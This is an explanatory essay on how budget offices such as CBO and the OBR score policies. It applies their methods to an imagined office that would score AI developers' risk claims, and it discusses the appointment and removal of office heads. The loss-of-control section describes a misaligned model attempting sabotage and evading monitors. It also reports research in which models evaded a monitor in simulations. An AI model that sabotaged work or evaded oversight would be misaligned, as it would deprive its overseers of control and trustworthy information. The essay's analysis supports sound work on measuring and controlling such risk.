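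A dynamic estimate starts from the conventional one. Analysts estimate the policy's direct effects on labour, investment and productivity, and use these to estimate changes in output, interest rates and inflation. They then calculate how those changes would affect tax receipts and government spending. The result depends heavily on how the government pays for the policy. In 2021 CBO found that the economic effects of an increase in infrastructure spending would reduce its cost by about a third if Congress paid for it by cutting other spending. If Congress borrowed the money, the economic effects would increase the cost by about a quarter, mainly because interest rates would rise and the borrowing would displace some private investment.

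CBO includes these effects in an official cost estimate only when Congress tells it to, through a House or Senate rule, a budget resolution or a request from one of the Budget Committees. Congress can also ask for them as supplementary information. As of 2024, a House rule required dynamic estimates, "to the extent practicable", for bills with budgetary effects above 0.25% of GDP in any year, or about $70–100 billion. A few congressional leaders could also designate a smaller bill as major. Elmendorf and colleagues found that very few of the roughly 2,700 estimates CBO published between 2019 and January 2024 were for bills large enough to qualify.

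The OBR puts economy-wide effects in its forecast rather than in the costings of individual measures. It adjusts its estimate of potential output (what the economy can sustainably produce) when there is credible evidence that a policy will have an "additional, durable, and significant" effect. Unlike the House rule, which depends on the size of the bill, this test depends on the size of the economic effect and the evidence for it. In October 2026 the OBR made no such adjustments. For example, it thought the Employment Rights Act would probably reduce output, but had no clear evidence that the reduction would exceed its threshold of 0.1%.

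### Whether to count the effects on the economy

One argument for dynamic estimates is that leaving out an effect biases the result, because it amounts to estimating the effect at zero. CBO's reviews of the research found that taxes and benefits affect how much people work. A scoring office that aims for the middle of the range of possible outcomes will tend to miss it if it ignores these effects.

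Immigration is the clearest example in Elmendorf and colleagues. A conventional estimate of a bill that lets in more immigrants counts the benefits they would claim. But it holds total income fixed, as if every dollar they earned were a dollar less for somebody else, so it includes no extra income or payroll tax. Almost any bill to expand immigration therefore appears to increase the deficit. When analysts count the new workers' taxes, admitting more highly skilled immigrants reduces the deficit, and the reduction is much larger than the increase in the conventional estimate.

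Dynamic estimates can also help settle arguments about growth. JCT has published both conventional and dynamic estimates for four significant tax bills, and economic effects reduced the estimated cost by between 5% and 26%. The biggest reduction was for the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017, from $1,456 billion to $1,071 billion. Republican lawmakers claimed that growth would fully offset the cost of the 2025 bill, a far larger effect than in any of these estimates. The earlier estimates can't show what the 2025 bill would do, since the bills differ, but they give people some idea of how large that claim is.

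The most practical objection to dynamic estimates is that they take longer, and Congress often wants figures quickly for a proposal that will change several times. When CBO examined three ways of cutting food assistance, it could not tell without detailed analysis whether some of them would make people work more or less. Elmendorf and colleagues think standard methods and reusable models would help, but accept that dynamic estimates would still be slower in most cases.

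Critics also argue that the effects are too uncertain to include. Elmendorf and colleagues show when this matters with a numerical example. Suppose the true effect of a policy is equally likely to be −1, 0, 1 or 2. A scorer who always leaves it out has a typical error of 1.2 (the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses). A scorer who predicts −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, respectively, cuts the error to 0.6. But one who predicts −3, −1, 2 and 4 has an error of 1.6, which is worse than ignoring the effect, despite ranking the four cases correctly. Including an uncertain effect improves the estimate only if the scorer is cautious about its size.

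Roll Call's *Complex Models Determine Dynamic Scoring* reported that some of the models assume people plan around what they expect the government to do. These models break down if debt grows forever, so analysts have to assume that Congress will eventually raise taxes or cut spending, although CBO and JCT normally refuse to predict what Congress will do. Elmendorf and colleagues argue that for most proposals analysts can avoid the question, or answer it fairly neutrally, over the next few decades. Their argument seems reasonable for a ten-year estimate, but the estimate then includes an assumption that has little to do with the bill.

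Some British evidence gives reason for caution. In 2023 the OBR assumed that expanding a programme of psychological therapy would get 10,000 more people into work, but the government never delivered the expansion. The OBR expected another programme, for people with health conditions and disabilities, to add around 25,000 jobs. It now expects that programme to support about a third fewer participants by 2028–29 than it had assumed. Economists could be right about how therapy affects employment and still be wrong about these policies, because the effect depends on what officials go on to do.

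Most bills have effects that are tiny compared with the whole economy, which is another objection to including them, but a tiny change in GDP can still be large next to the cost of a modest bill. Including these effects changes the sign of the immigration estimate, however few people the bill admits.

Dynamic estimates could also damage the agencies' credibility. They are more complicated, so members of Congress find them harder to follow, and interested parties can press the agencies to favour studies that suit them. Elmendorf and colleagues agree that credibility is crucial, but reply that CBO has already adopted much more complicated methods for health policy, and that leaving out effects everyone expects also damages trust. Their reply is weaker than it looks, because the growth effects of tax cuts are among the most partisan questions in American economics. In the duty example, the department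 and the office disagreed about one elasticity. With dynamic effects they could also disagree about employment, investment and interest rates, and few readers could judge which was right.

Elmendorf and colleagues recommend dynamic estimates only for some policies. They see the best case where research is plentiful and policies come in simple units, such as numbers of skilled immigrants or dollars of research funding. Health policy is harder because proposals differ so much in structure. For a few immigration bills, CBO and JCT have used a compromise. They count the taxes that additional people would pay on their earnings but leave out the wider effects on investment and interest rates. This corrects the largest error in the conventional estimate, and a member of Congress could follow the additional assumptions.

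## How the same steps could score an AI developer's risk claim

An office that scored AI risk claims could follow much the same procedure as CBO or the OBR. It would establish exactly what the developer is claiming, choose a baseline, break the harm into factors, estimate each one itself, and publish the result with its reasoning. The first step would take more work than it does for budgets, because developers don't write risk claims in legislative language.

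### Turning a rating into something an office can score

A rating such as "low risk of catastrophic misuse" leaves out the size of the harm, the period and the deployment. Definitions of catastrophe vary so much that a model could easily be "low risk" by one and not by another. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. Chin has in mind several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global order.

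The period a risk claim covers can also mislead. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. A 10% chance over five years is only about 2% a year, so a developer that switched to annual figures would look nearly five times safer without reducing its risk.

Just as CBO scores a bill as written, the office would score the system as the company actually runs it. Anthropic's own assessment assumed that its bioweapon filters were always on, but they weren't, so the office would not have used that assumption.

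The next step is to set the baseline. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could calculate marginal risk. The developer first estimates the risk without its AI assistant, based on how much time people would need to cause the harm and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. It then estimates the risk with the assistant deployed and its safeguards running, and subtracts the first estimate from the second to get the marginal risk.

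But "without its AI assistant" could mean with no AI at all, or with every other company's models still available. Suppose that attempts at some attack succeed 0.1% of the time without AI, 0.15% of the time with the models already on sale, and 0.2% of the time with a new one. The new model adds 0.1 percentage points by the first baseline and 0.05 by the second. Developers would prefer the second, and if several of them released similar models at once, each could truthfully report that it had added almost nothing. An office could avoid this by publishing both figures.

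It is also becoming hard to observe what happens without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on attacks made without AI to become scarce as attackers adopt it undetected. Researchers may have to recruit people and have some of them work without AI.

### A misuse example

Suppose a developer rates the risk that its model helps someone carry out a particular kind of mass-casualty attack as "very low", and the office asks for the numbers behind the rating. The developer expects 10 serious attempts a year by people trying to use the model. It estimates that its safeguards stop 98% of these attempts and that the model raises the chance of success for the rest by 0.05 percentage points.

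10 × 0.02 × 0.0005 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year

The office thinks there will be 20 attempts, that 10% will get past the safeguards, and that the model adds 0.1 points.

20 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 a year

(Strictly, each product is the expected number of extra successful attacks a year. When the number is this small, it is almost the same as the probability of one.)

| Factor | Developer | Office | Office's figure ÷ developer's |
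|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Share that get past safeguards | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Increase in the chance of success | 0.05 points | 0.1 points | 2 |
| Extra risk a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 20 |

The office's score is twenty times the developer's, though their estimates differ by at most a factor of five on any one question. If the office accepted only the developer's estimate for safeguards, its score would fall from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500. Accepting only the developer's estimate for attempts, or only its estimate for the increase in success, would lower the score to 1 in 1,000. The two sides should therefore discuss safeguards first.

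Safeguards are also the easiest factor to test. The office could pay skilled people to spend weeks trying to get forbidden help from the deployed system, and count how often they succeed. It would still have to judge how persistent real attackers are, since someone who tries for a month will succeed more often than someone who gives up after an hour. It would also have to check that the safeguards run everywhere. If filters stop 98% of attempts but are switched off on a channel that carries a tenth of the traffic, about 12% of attempts get through.

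The number of attempts is harder to estimate. A developer searching its usage logs will find only the attackers it recognises. Police and intelligence agencies know about some plots that never involved the model. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining usage logs with threat intelligence and incident databases, but warn that incident records seldom show whether an attacker used AI. The office and the developer might never agree on a figure, but this disagreement accounts for only a factor of two.

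To measure the increase in success, researchers can run a trial in which some participants have the model and others don't. In a 2024 exercise by RAND, an American research institute, teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reports that access to a language model made little difference. That finding is a poor guide to today's models, which are far stronger.

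No trial could measure the whole effect directly. Detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.2% by the usual statistical standards would take about 110,000 participants in each group, even if it were ethical to let them finish. Researchers would have to test individual steps, such as whether novices can complete a difficult laboratory procedure, and infer the rest.

Part of this disagreement may come from different baselines rather than different evidence. If the developer measured its 0.05 points against models already on sale, and the office measured its 0.1 points against a world without AI, both could be right.

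### Filling in the factors when data are scarce

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) have already built a more detailed chain like this one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They start with a specific scenario and estimate four factors as they would be without AI: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of completing each step of the attack, and the damage if it succeeds. They then choose measurable indicators of what a model can do, such as its scores on standard tests, and ask experts how much a given score should change each factor.

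Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine security experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. The researchers also had language models give estimates as simulated experts, and a human expert checked these for implausible values. In some scenarios AI increased the risk by making each attack more likely to work, and in others by allowing more attacks or letting less skilled people attempt them.

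Cybersecurity is close to the most favourable case for the method, because defenders have catalogued attackers' techniques for years. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most advanced AI as "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries. Expert judgement may be the only option when data are sparse, but researchers have barely studied how well it works for frontier AI.

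Experts can disagree widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 1,321 AI researchers with those of language models on the same question. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The language models' mean was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%.

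The models may agree because many of them learn from similar text and repeat the same opinions, so their agreement is not a good reason to prefer their answers. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to ask AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems, which is a problem for Abaluck's plan for automated forecasters. Superforecasters are another option, but nobody knows whether they can judge something as technical as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

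If an office did rely on experts, it should publish how widely they disagreed as well as their average estimate. It would also help to ask them about each factor separately, because two people who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and 50% have little to discuss until they know which factor they disagree about.

### From three estimates to a range

An AI office would have less reason than CBO to publish a single figure, because its factors are so uncertain. Suppose that, in the misuse example, the office is 90% confident that each factor's true value lies between half and double its estimate. Murray and colleagues combine such uncertainties by simulation. They draw a random value for each factor, multiply the values, and repeat this many times.

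If the office's errors on the three factors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the 90% range for the risk runs from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 150. (This assumes the office is as likely to be too high as too low by any given multiple.) If the errors always go in the same direction, the range is wider, from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 60. The central figure is 1 in 500 in both cases.

Jackson and colleagues say most current risk models assume that their factors are unrelated, which they think is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating the links between factors is a lot of work, because five factors have 10 pairs and ten factors have 45. That is a good argument for a short chain, since a long one rests on many more guesses even though it can look more scientific.

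The office would also have to choose between the median, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and the average, which is higher when a few outcomes are much worse than the rest. If the errors are unrelated, the median is 1 in 500 and the average is about 1 in 380. Anyone who wants to multiply the risk by the number of deaths needs the average.

Nobody can check the final figure against a record of past catastrophes, as an insurer can check a flood model against past floods. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the model instead, for instance by using a trial to check experts' estimates of how much AI helps novice hackers. They also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Even when the totals differ, the same safeguards may help most in each model. In the example, the developer's and the office's estimates differ by a factor of twenty, but both would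 find that halving the share of attempts that get through halves the risk.

### Separating the scenario writers from the estimators

So far the developer has supplied both the scenario and the numbers, which lets it choose a harm against which its safeguards work well. Carpenter and colleagues propose a division of labour for AI catastrophes similar to the one in Congress, where a member writes a bill and CBO estimates its cost.

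Terrorism insurance provides a precedent. The US Treasury has made insurers estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, in a scenario that specifies the street corner, date, hour, amount of explosive and wind. No such attack has ever happened, but the scenario is detailed enough for an insurer to count the buildings and workers affected.

Under the proposal, an agency, which could be a government body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed scenario of an AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, people who price insurance, then estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The agency combines these estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the scenario and the updated figures, and starts again with a new scenario.

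Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round moves an event into the imagined group, where underwriters can put a number on it. For each kind of event, the basic calculation is:

expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event

They use this to work out what an analyst misses by never writing scenarios. Suppose one kind of attack would happen once in 100 years on average and cost $200 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion a year. If analysts who don't write scenarios have a 25% chance of thinking of it anyway, their estimates will average $0.5 billion, which is $1.5 billion too low, and will understate how widely losses could vary. Writing scenarios helps most in the early rounds, since other analysts may gradually think of the same events. The agency should stop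 when another round would cost more than it is worth, but that point might never come if AI keeps creating new kinds of risk.

The mathematics is less persuasive than it looks because the model measures the other analysts' error against the estimate that the scenarios produce, and assumes those analysts can't make a better one. If the underwriters exaggerated the $2 billion, the model would still count a lower figure as a mistake.

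Carpenter and colleagues consider exaggeration separately. Anxious underwriters could make a regulator halt a safe technology, especially in the early rounds, when a single estimate has more influence on the total. Sceptical underwriters have the opposite effect, because they can give a frightening story a probability close to zero. The main argument for separating the underwriters from the people who write the stories is that people who have spent months working out how a disaster could happen are poorly placed to judge how likely it is.

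A scoring office would face two other difficulties. First, the terrorism exercise mainly asks insurers to estimate losses, while an AI office would mostly need probabilities, so the exercise is weakest as a precedent for the office's main task. Second, the more detailed a scenario is, the less likely that exact version is. The Atlanta bomb could go off on another day or in another city, so someone has to decide how many similar events each scenario represents.

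The total across scenarios still omits any risk that nobody thought of. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current methods therefore produce lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help a company decide which safeguard to improve first, but it is a bad basis for declaring a model safe. An office that published one would have to label it clearly.

### Conventions to settle before the first score

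An office should fix its conventions before it receives any claims, since a rule that it adopted halfway through a dispute would look like a verdict on the company. Besides the definition of catastrophe, the misuse example raises at least these questions:

| Question | Possible rules | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| What is the baseline? | No AI, or the models already on sale | The model adds 0.1 points or 0.05 |
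| Do safeguards count as promised or as tested? | The developer's description, or the office's own tests | 2% get through, or 10% |
| Does the model attract new attackers? | Hold the number of attempts fixed, or count the newcomers | 1 in 500, or about 1 in 330 |
| Which central figure comes first? | Median or average | 1 in 500, or about 1 in 380 |
| What about harms nobody has described? | Leave them out and label the score a lower bound, or add an allowance | Unknown |
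| When does a score expire? | On a fixed date, or when the evidence changes | None at first |

The question of whether to count new attackers resembles the dispute over dynamic estimates. The office's chain includes only people who would have made an attempt anyway. Suppose the model also leads five people a year to try who otherwise never would have, and 10% of them get past the safeguards. The full 0.2% chance of success for each person who gets past counts as added risk, because without the model that person would not have attacked. That adds 5 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, which raises the office's score by half. The case for counting newcomers is strong, since helping unskilled people is one of the main dangers of these models, but the office would have very little evidence about how many there are.

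Scores would also go out of date quickly. A typical risk model describes one way of attacking and one set of defences, while attackers and defenders keep adapting. An office could build those reactions into the model, but would need many more estimates. The workshop participants generally wanted updates whenever the evidence changed substantially, for example after the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. That would suit AI better than the OBR's two forecasts a year. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumption behind every factor, so that the office knows which scores new evidence affects.

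### A loss-of-control claim

In the misuse example, humans set out to cause harm and the steps are familiar. The steps are much harder to write down for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside effective human control and people find it very hard or impossible to regain it. Chin found that people who warn of a sudden AI takeover rarely describe the physical steps. They usually claim that a takeover is the default outcome once somebody builds a superintelligent system. A gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more of the economy to AI, involves many systems and may have no single event that an office could date.

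An office could start with a narrower claim, such as Anthropic's about harm from unnoticed misalignment. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is misaligned in a way that leads it to attempt sabotage, that such a model would make 1,000 attempts a year, and that monitors miss 1% of attempts. Multiplying these gives 0.1, which looks like a 1 in 10 chance of undetected sabotage.

That would be wrong because all 1,000 attempts come from one model, which is either misaligned or not, whereas the 20 attempts in the misuse example come from separate people. There is a 99% chance of no sabotage and a 1% chance of about ten undetected attempts, so the probability of at least one undetected attempt is about 1 in 100. If the company shuts the model down the first time it catches an attempt, the model has to evade the monitors on its first try to achieve anything, and the probability falls to 1 in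 10,000.

The same three estimates can therefore produce answers that differ by a factor of a thousand, depending on how the office writes the chain. The last two answers differ because of how the company would respond to a warning, so the office would have to examine that response as closely as it examines the monitors. It would need to ask who receives alerts, how quickly they act, and whether they have the authority to shut the model down.

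*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for such questions. Analysts map who or what is supposed to control a system and look for ways each control could fail. This can expose organisational weaknesses that tests of the model would miss. The method doesn't estimate probabilities, so an office could use it to write the chain but would need another way to fill in the numbers.

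The 1% chance of misalignment is the hardest number to estimate. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made one of the more concrete attempts to measure something close to it. They gave 13 models a set of 29 tests covering misaligned motives, the ability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three results into a single score, reasoning that a dangerous system needs all three. Then they placed the models in 400 simulated cases and counted how often each model achieved a harmful objective without the monitor noticing.

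Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 between score and average failure rate. For individual scenarios rather than averages, the correlation was 0.57. Ability alone did not explain the results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to differences in how well the models evaded monitoring.

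This is useful evidence that short, cheap tests can predict behaviour in longer simulations. But Huang and colleagues built the simulations from the same list of traits that the tests measure. The monitor was GPT-4.1, an old model, and it reviewed each case only after the case had finished. They describe the score as a measure of how close a system is to conditions in which people could lose control. A system that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as likely to escape, and nobody has observed enough real cases to convert scores into probabilities.

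An office that couldn't estimate the chance of misalignment could say so, as the OBR does when it can't judge a costing, and still score the rest of the chain. It might report that, if the model attempted sabotage, the first attempt would have a 1% chance of going unnoticed. Readers could then multiply that figure by their own estimate of the chance of misalignment. An estimate of 0.1% would give a risk of 1 in 100,000, and an estimate of 10% would give 1 in 1,000.

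## Appointment, removal and funding: what keeps a scoring office independent

In the misuse example, the office's score was twenty times the developer's. An office that publishes results like that will make enemies, and some of them will want to replace its head, cut its budget or narrow its remit. Fiscal offices face the same pressure from governments, and they rely for protection partly on statutes and partly on habits that politicians could drop.

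### What the law secures

The President has no say in who runs CBO. Under its founding statute (published on govinfo), the Speaker of the House and the President pro tempore of the Senate, a senior member of the majority party, appoint the director after considering recommendations from both chambers' Budget Committees. They must make the appointment without regard to political affiliation, and the director must hire staff the same way. The director's four-year term ends on 3 January of the year before a presidential election, when a new Congress begins.

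Removing a director is simpler because either chamber can do it by resolution. The statute doesn't require a reason, so a majority of the House could dismiss a director over one unwelcome estimate. According to Budget Counsel's *CBA, as Enacted (Contents)*, the Senate's 1974 bill also let either chamber remove the director, but it sought to strengthen the position by setting a six-year term and requiring both chambers to approve the appointment. The House bill let the Speaker choose the director on the House Budget Committee's recommendation.

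Britain's *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires the chancellor to get the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee before appointing or dismissing the OBR's chair and two other senior members. George Osborne, the chancellor who introduced the veto, wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body", according to the committee. The veto's strength depends on who sits on the committee. In September 2026 seven of its eleven members belonged to the governing Labour Party, so blocking a nominee would have required some of them to vote against their own party's chancellor.

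Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimates the cost of policies for members of parliament. Until a 2017 reform, the government could dismiss the officer at will. Now both chambers must approve the appointment, and the government can dismiss the officer only for cause and at the chambers' request.

| Post | Who appoints | Term | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO director | Leaders of the House and Senate | 4 years, renewable | Either chamber, without giving a reason |
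| OBR chair | The chancellor, with the Treasury Committee's consent | 5 years | The chancellor, with the Treasury Committee's consent |
| Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer | The government, with both chambers' approval | 7 years, renewable | The government, for cause, at both chambers' request |
| US comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The President, with the Senate's consent | 15 years, not renewable | Congress, by impeachment or for reasons listed in law |

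The 2014 principles for independent fiscal institutions from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommend choosing leaders on merit, writing their term and the grounds for dismissal into law, and preferably setting a term that doesn't follow the electoral cycle. CBO falls well short of the recommendation on dismissal. Its director's four-year term doesn't follow presidential elections, but the congressional leaders who appoint the director have often just won control of their chamber.

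A statute can also protect an office by requiring it to do certain work. The OBR must publish two forecasts a year, whether or not the chancellor wants them. Its non-executive members must by law report each year on whether the office has been able to work with complete discretion, and impartially, objectively and transparently. They formed an oversight board in September 2011, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Annual report and accounts 2011-12* (2012). If a chancellor pressured the forecasters, these members would have to decide whether to say so publicly.

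Funding is less secure. The OECD principles suggest multi-year funding commitments, but Congress funds CBO annually, so the people whose bills it scores also decide its budget. The OBR depends on funding from the Treasury, whose costings it checks. Ireland protects its Fiscal Advisory Council better by paying it directly from the state's central fund, up to a ceiling that rises with inflation, so the council doesn't need a yearly vote.

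### What depends on custom

Most of what makes CBO look impartial isn't in its statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office* (2019) describes an informal practice in which the House and Senate Budget Committees take turns recommending a director and the leaders of the two chambers accept the recommendation, though nothing requires them to. The report records two resignations and several late appointments up to 2019, but no removals in more than forty years, even though either chamber could have removed a director for any reason.

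Custom also keeps CBO from recommending policies. Its first director, Alice Rivlin, established the practice, and her successors have kept it. The statute does not ban recommendations, and it requires CBO to discuss alternative ways of dividing up the budget in its annual report. British law is stricter and forbids the OBR to consider the effects of any alternative to the government's policies.

The Dutch CPB's independence depends more on custom than on law. It is formally part of the economics ministry, whose minister appoints its director, yet Dutch politicians accept its forecasts and submit their manifestos for it to cost. The CPB shows that an office can earn trust with very little legal protection, but that custom took decades to form, and a new office would not have it.

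### A vacancy at the OBR

Richard Hughes resigned as the OBR's chair on 1 December 2025, after outsiders gained early access to one of its reports. The Treasury then took more than six months to nominate a successor, the economist Jonathan Haskel. The Treasury Committee approved him in July 2026 but complained about the process. It said it had moved quickly this time, but that a future committee would be entitled to ignore any Treasury request to hurry.

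The delay shows a gap in the law, though not that the Treasury wanted a weaker OBR. The committee can veto a nominee but can't make the chancellor propose one, so a government that disliked the OBR could leave the post of chair vacant without having to defend an unsuitable candidate.

CBO's statute deals with vacancies better. A director whose term has ended can stay until a successor arrives, and the deputy takes over if the director leaves. These rules keep the office running, but they don't make Congress appoint a successor quickly. Rudolph Penner left in April 1987, four months after his term ended, and two acting directors ran CBO for nearly two years before Congress's leaders appointed Robert Reischauer. Even a competent acting head has less standing in an argument with the people who are still deciding whom to appoint.

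### The nomination to lead GAO

GAO audits federal spending for Congress and doesn't score bills, but its head has the strongest legal protection in the table. The comptroller general serves a single 15-year term, so has no need to seek reappointment. Under the statute, also on govinfo, Congress can remove the comptroller general only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for reasons such as neglect of duty or permanent disability. A joint resolution needs the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

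The appointment process set by law is also meant to be bipartisan. When the post falls vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties must recommend at least three people to the President. Budget Counsel's *Comptroller General* lists three appointments that followed this process, in 1981, 1998 and 2010. Gene Dodaro's 2010 appointment followed a year-long search and interviews with 13 applicants, and the Senate confirmed him without opposition, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*.

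Dodaro retired at the end of 2025. On 16 November 2026, with Republicans about to lose control of the Senate, the White House nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the President's budget office (OMB), to replace him, although the commission had never met.

Ueland's job made the choice especially awkward. GAO had found that OMB violated the Impoundment Control Act, which restricts the President's power to withhold money that Congress has approved, 12 times. The comptroller general can sue to release such money, so Ueland would decide whether to sue his former colleagues. At his hearing he promised to act independently. He also said he had deliberately not read GAO's findings, to avoid prejudging them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog* (2026).

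People disagree about whether the nomination broke the law. Dodaro and another former comptroller general, David Walker, argued in an article for Fortune that the commission's list is a legal requirement. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supported Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was unsure about "the spirit of the law", WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reports. The text gives some support to both. It says that the commission "shall recommend" candidates, but no sentence forbids the President to nominate somebody else. (A sentence that did might be unconstitutional, since the Constitution gives the President the power to nominate.)

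Congressional leaders must produce a list, and the statute provides no remedy if they don't meet. In this case, Congress neglected its own safeguard before the President bypassed it. Republican senator Lisa Murkowski had no objection to Ueland personally, but told the New York Times that senators had "chosen to look the other way on our own law", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*.

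A Senate committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 along party lines on 1 December (FedScoop, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). His confirmation was still uncertain the next day. Republicans have been confirming nominees in batches, but the retiring Republican senator Thom Tillis was keeping Ueland out of the year-end package (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised a bipartisan selection process if Democrats get to run one (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*).

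A group of 540 former GAO employees explained in an open letter why the appointment process matters even if the nominee turns out to be fair. If one party regards GAO's leadership as partisan, they wrote, even the strongest evidence "becomes easy to dismiss". A scoring office is at least as vulnerable, because few readers can check its estimates and most must decide whether to trust the people who made them.

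The 15-year term makes the appointment even more important, because the value of strong protection against removal depends on who is appointed. If the Senate confirms Ueland, the rules that protect the comptroller general from political pressure will protect him from Congress until about 2041. CBO's director has much weaker protection, but a poorly chosen director serves four years at most unless Congress's leaders reappoint them or fail to name a replacement.

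### What the US Supreme Court allows

Since June 2026, Congress probably can't give an AI office both the power to restrain developers and a head whom the President can't dismiss.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains why the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June, by six votes to three, that the President can dismiss without cause members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The ruling overturned the 1935 case *Humphrey's Executor*, under which Congress could limit such dismissals. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so officials who exercise that power must answer to the President, who must be able to dismiss them.

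The Court didn't fully define executive power, but it said that an agency uses that power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Writing binding rules for companies, judging cases against them and suing them on behalf of the United States all count. The ruling applies directly only to the FTC, but dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service thinks are now precarious.

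On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". The dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only the agency that sets monetary policy should be exempt. An AI office founded in the 2020s would have no such tradition to justify an exemption.

An older case, *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), rules out the other obvious option, giving the power to an official who answers to Congress. It concerned the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, which set yearly limits on the federal deficit. CBO and OMB each estimated the deficit and the cuts needed to meet the limit, and reported to the comptroller general, Charles Bowsher. He reviewed their figures and decided on the cuts, which the President then had to order.

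The Court struck this down because Bowsher was interpreting the law and deciding how to apply it, which is executive work, and Congress could remove him. The Court ruled this way even though Congress could remove him only for listed reasons and had never tried. In 1987 Congress gave the decision to OMB instead, and CBO's figures became advisory.

### Under Congress or under the President

Congress could put an AI office in the legislative branch, alongside CBO. The President couldn't dismiss its head, but the office could only advise. In the misuse example, it could publish its estimate of 1 in 500 but couldn't stop the developer from releasing the model the next day.

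An office that scores AI risk claims should copy CBO's method of appointment rather than GAO's. The President appoints the heads of both GAO and the Library of Congress with the Senate's consent, and in May 2025 President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress even though the Library serves Congress. Congressional leaders appoint CBO's director, so a president has a much weaker basis for claiming a power to remove one.

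An advisory office could still come into conflict with *Slaughter* if it had to compel developers to cooperate. CBO gets most of its data from government agencies, so it rarely has to demand anything from a private company. An AI office would need developers' test results and logs, and fining a company for withholding them would look very much like executing a mandate against a private party. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but that is slow and depends on the committee's chair. Congress could instead require developers to report to an executive agency and require that agency to pass the data on, as agencies already must when CBO asks, but the President's appointees would then control the collection of data from developers.

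The alternative is an executive agency that can act on its own scores, like the Department of Energy programme in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. After *Slaughter*, the President could probably fire the head of such an agency at will. A president who wanted a model released for military reasons, or to stay ahead of China, could then replace the head before the score came out. The agency could stop a dangerous release, but it would be most likely to lose its independence when it tried to.

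A new executive office would take a considerable risk in relying on legal protection from removal, even if it only published estimates and gave orders to nobody. Before *Slaughter*, the Court recognised an exception for expert bodies without substantial executive power, but it derived that exception from *Humphrey's Executor*, and the *Slaughter* majority declared anything left of *Humphrey's* overruled.

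The Congressional Research Service lists other ways for Congress to influence agencies whose heads it can't protect from removal. Congress could require Senate confirmation of those heads, or require a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote before the agency acts. These requirements suit an agency whose actions people fear, but not a scoring office, because anyone who wanted to prevent a score would only have to leave seats empty or persuade a minority to vote against publication.

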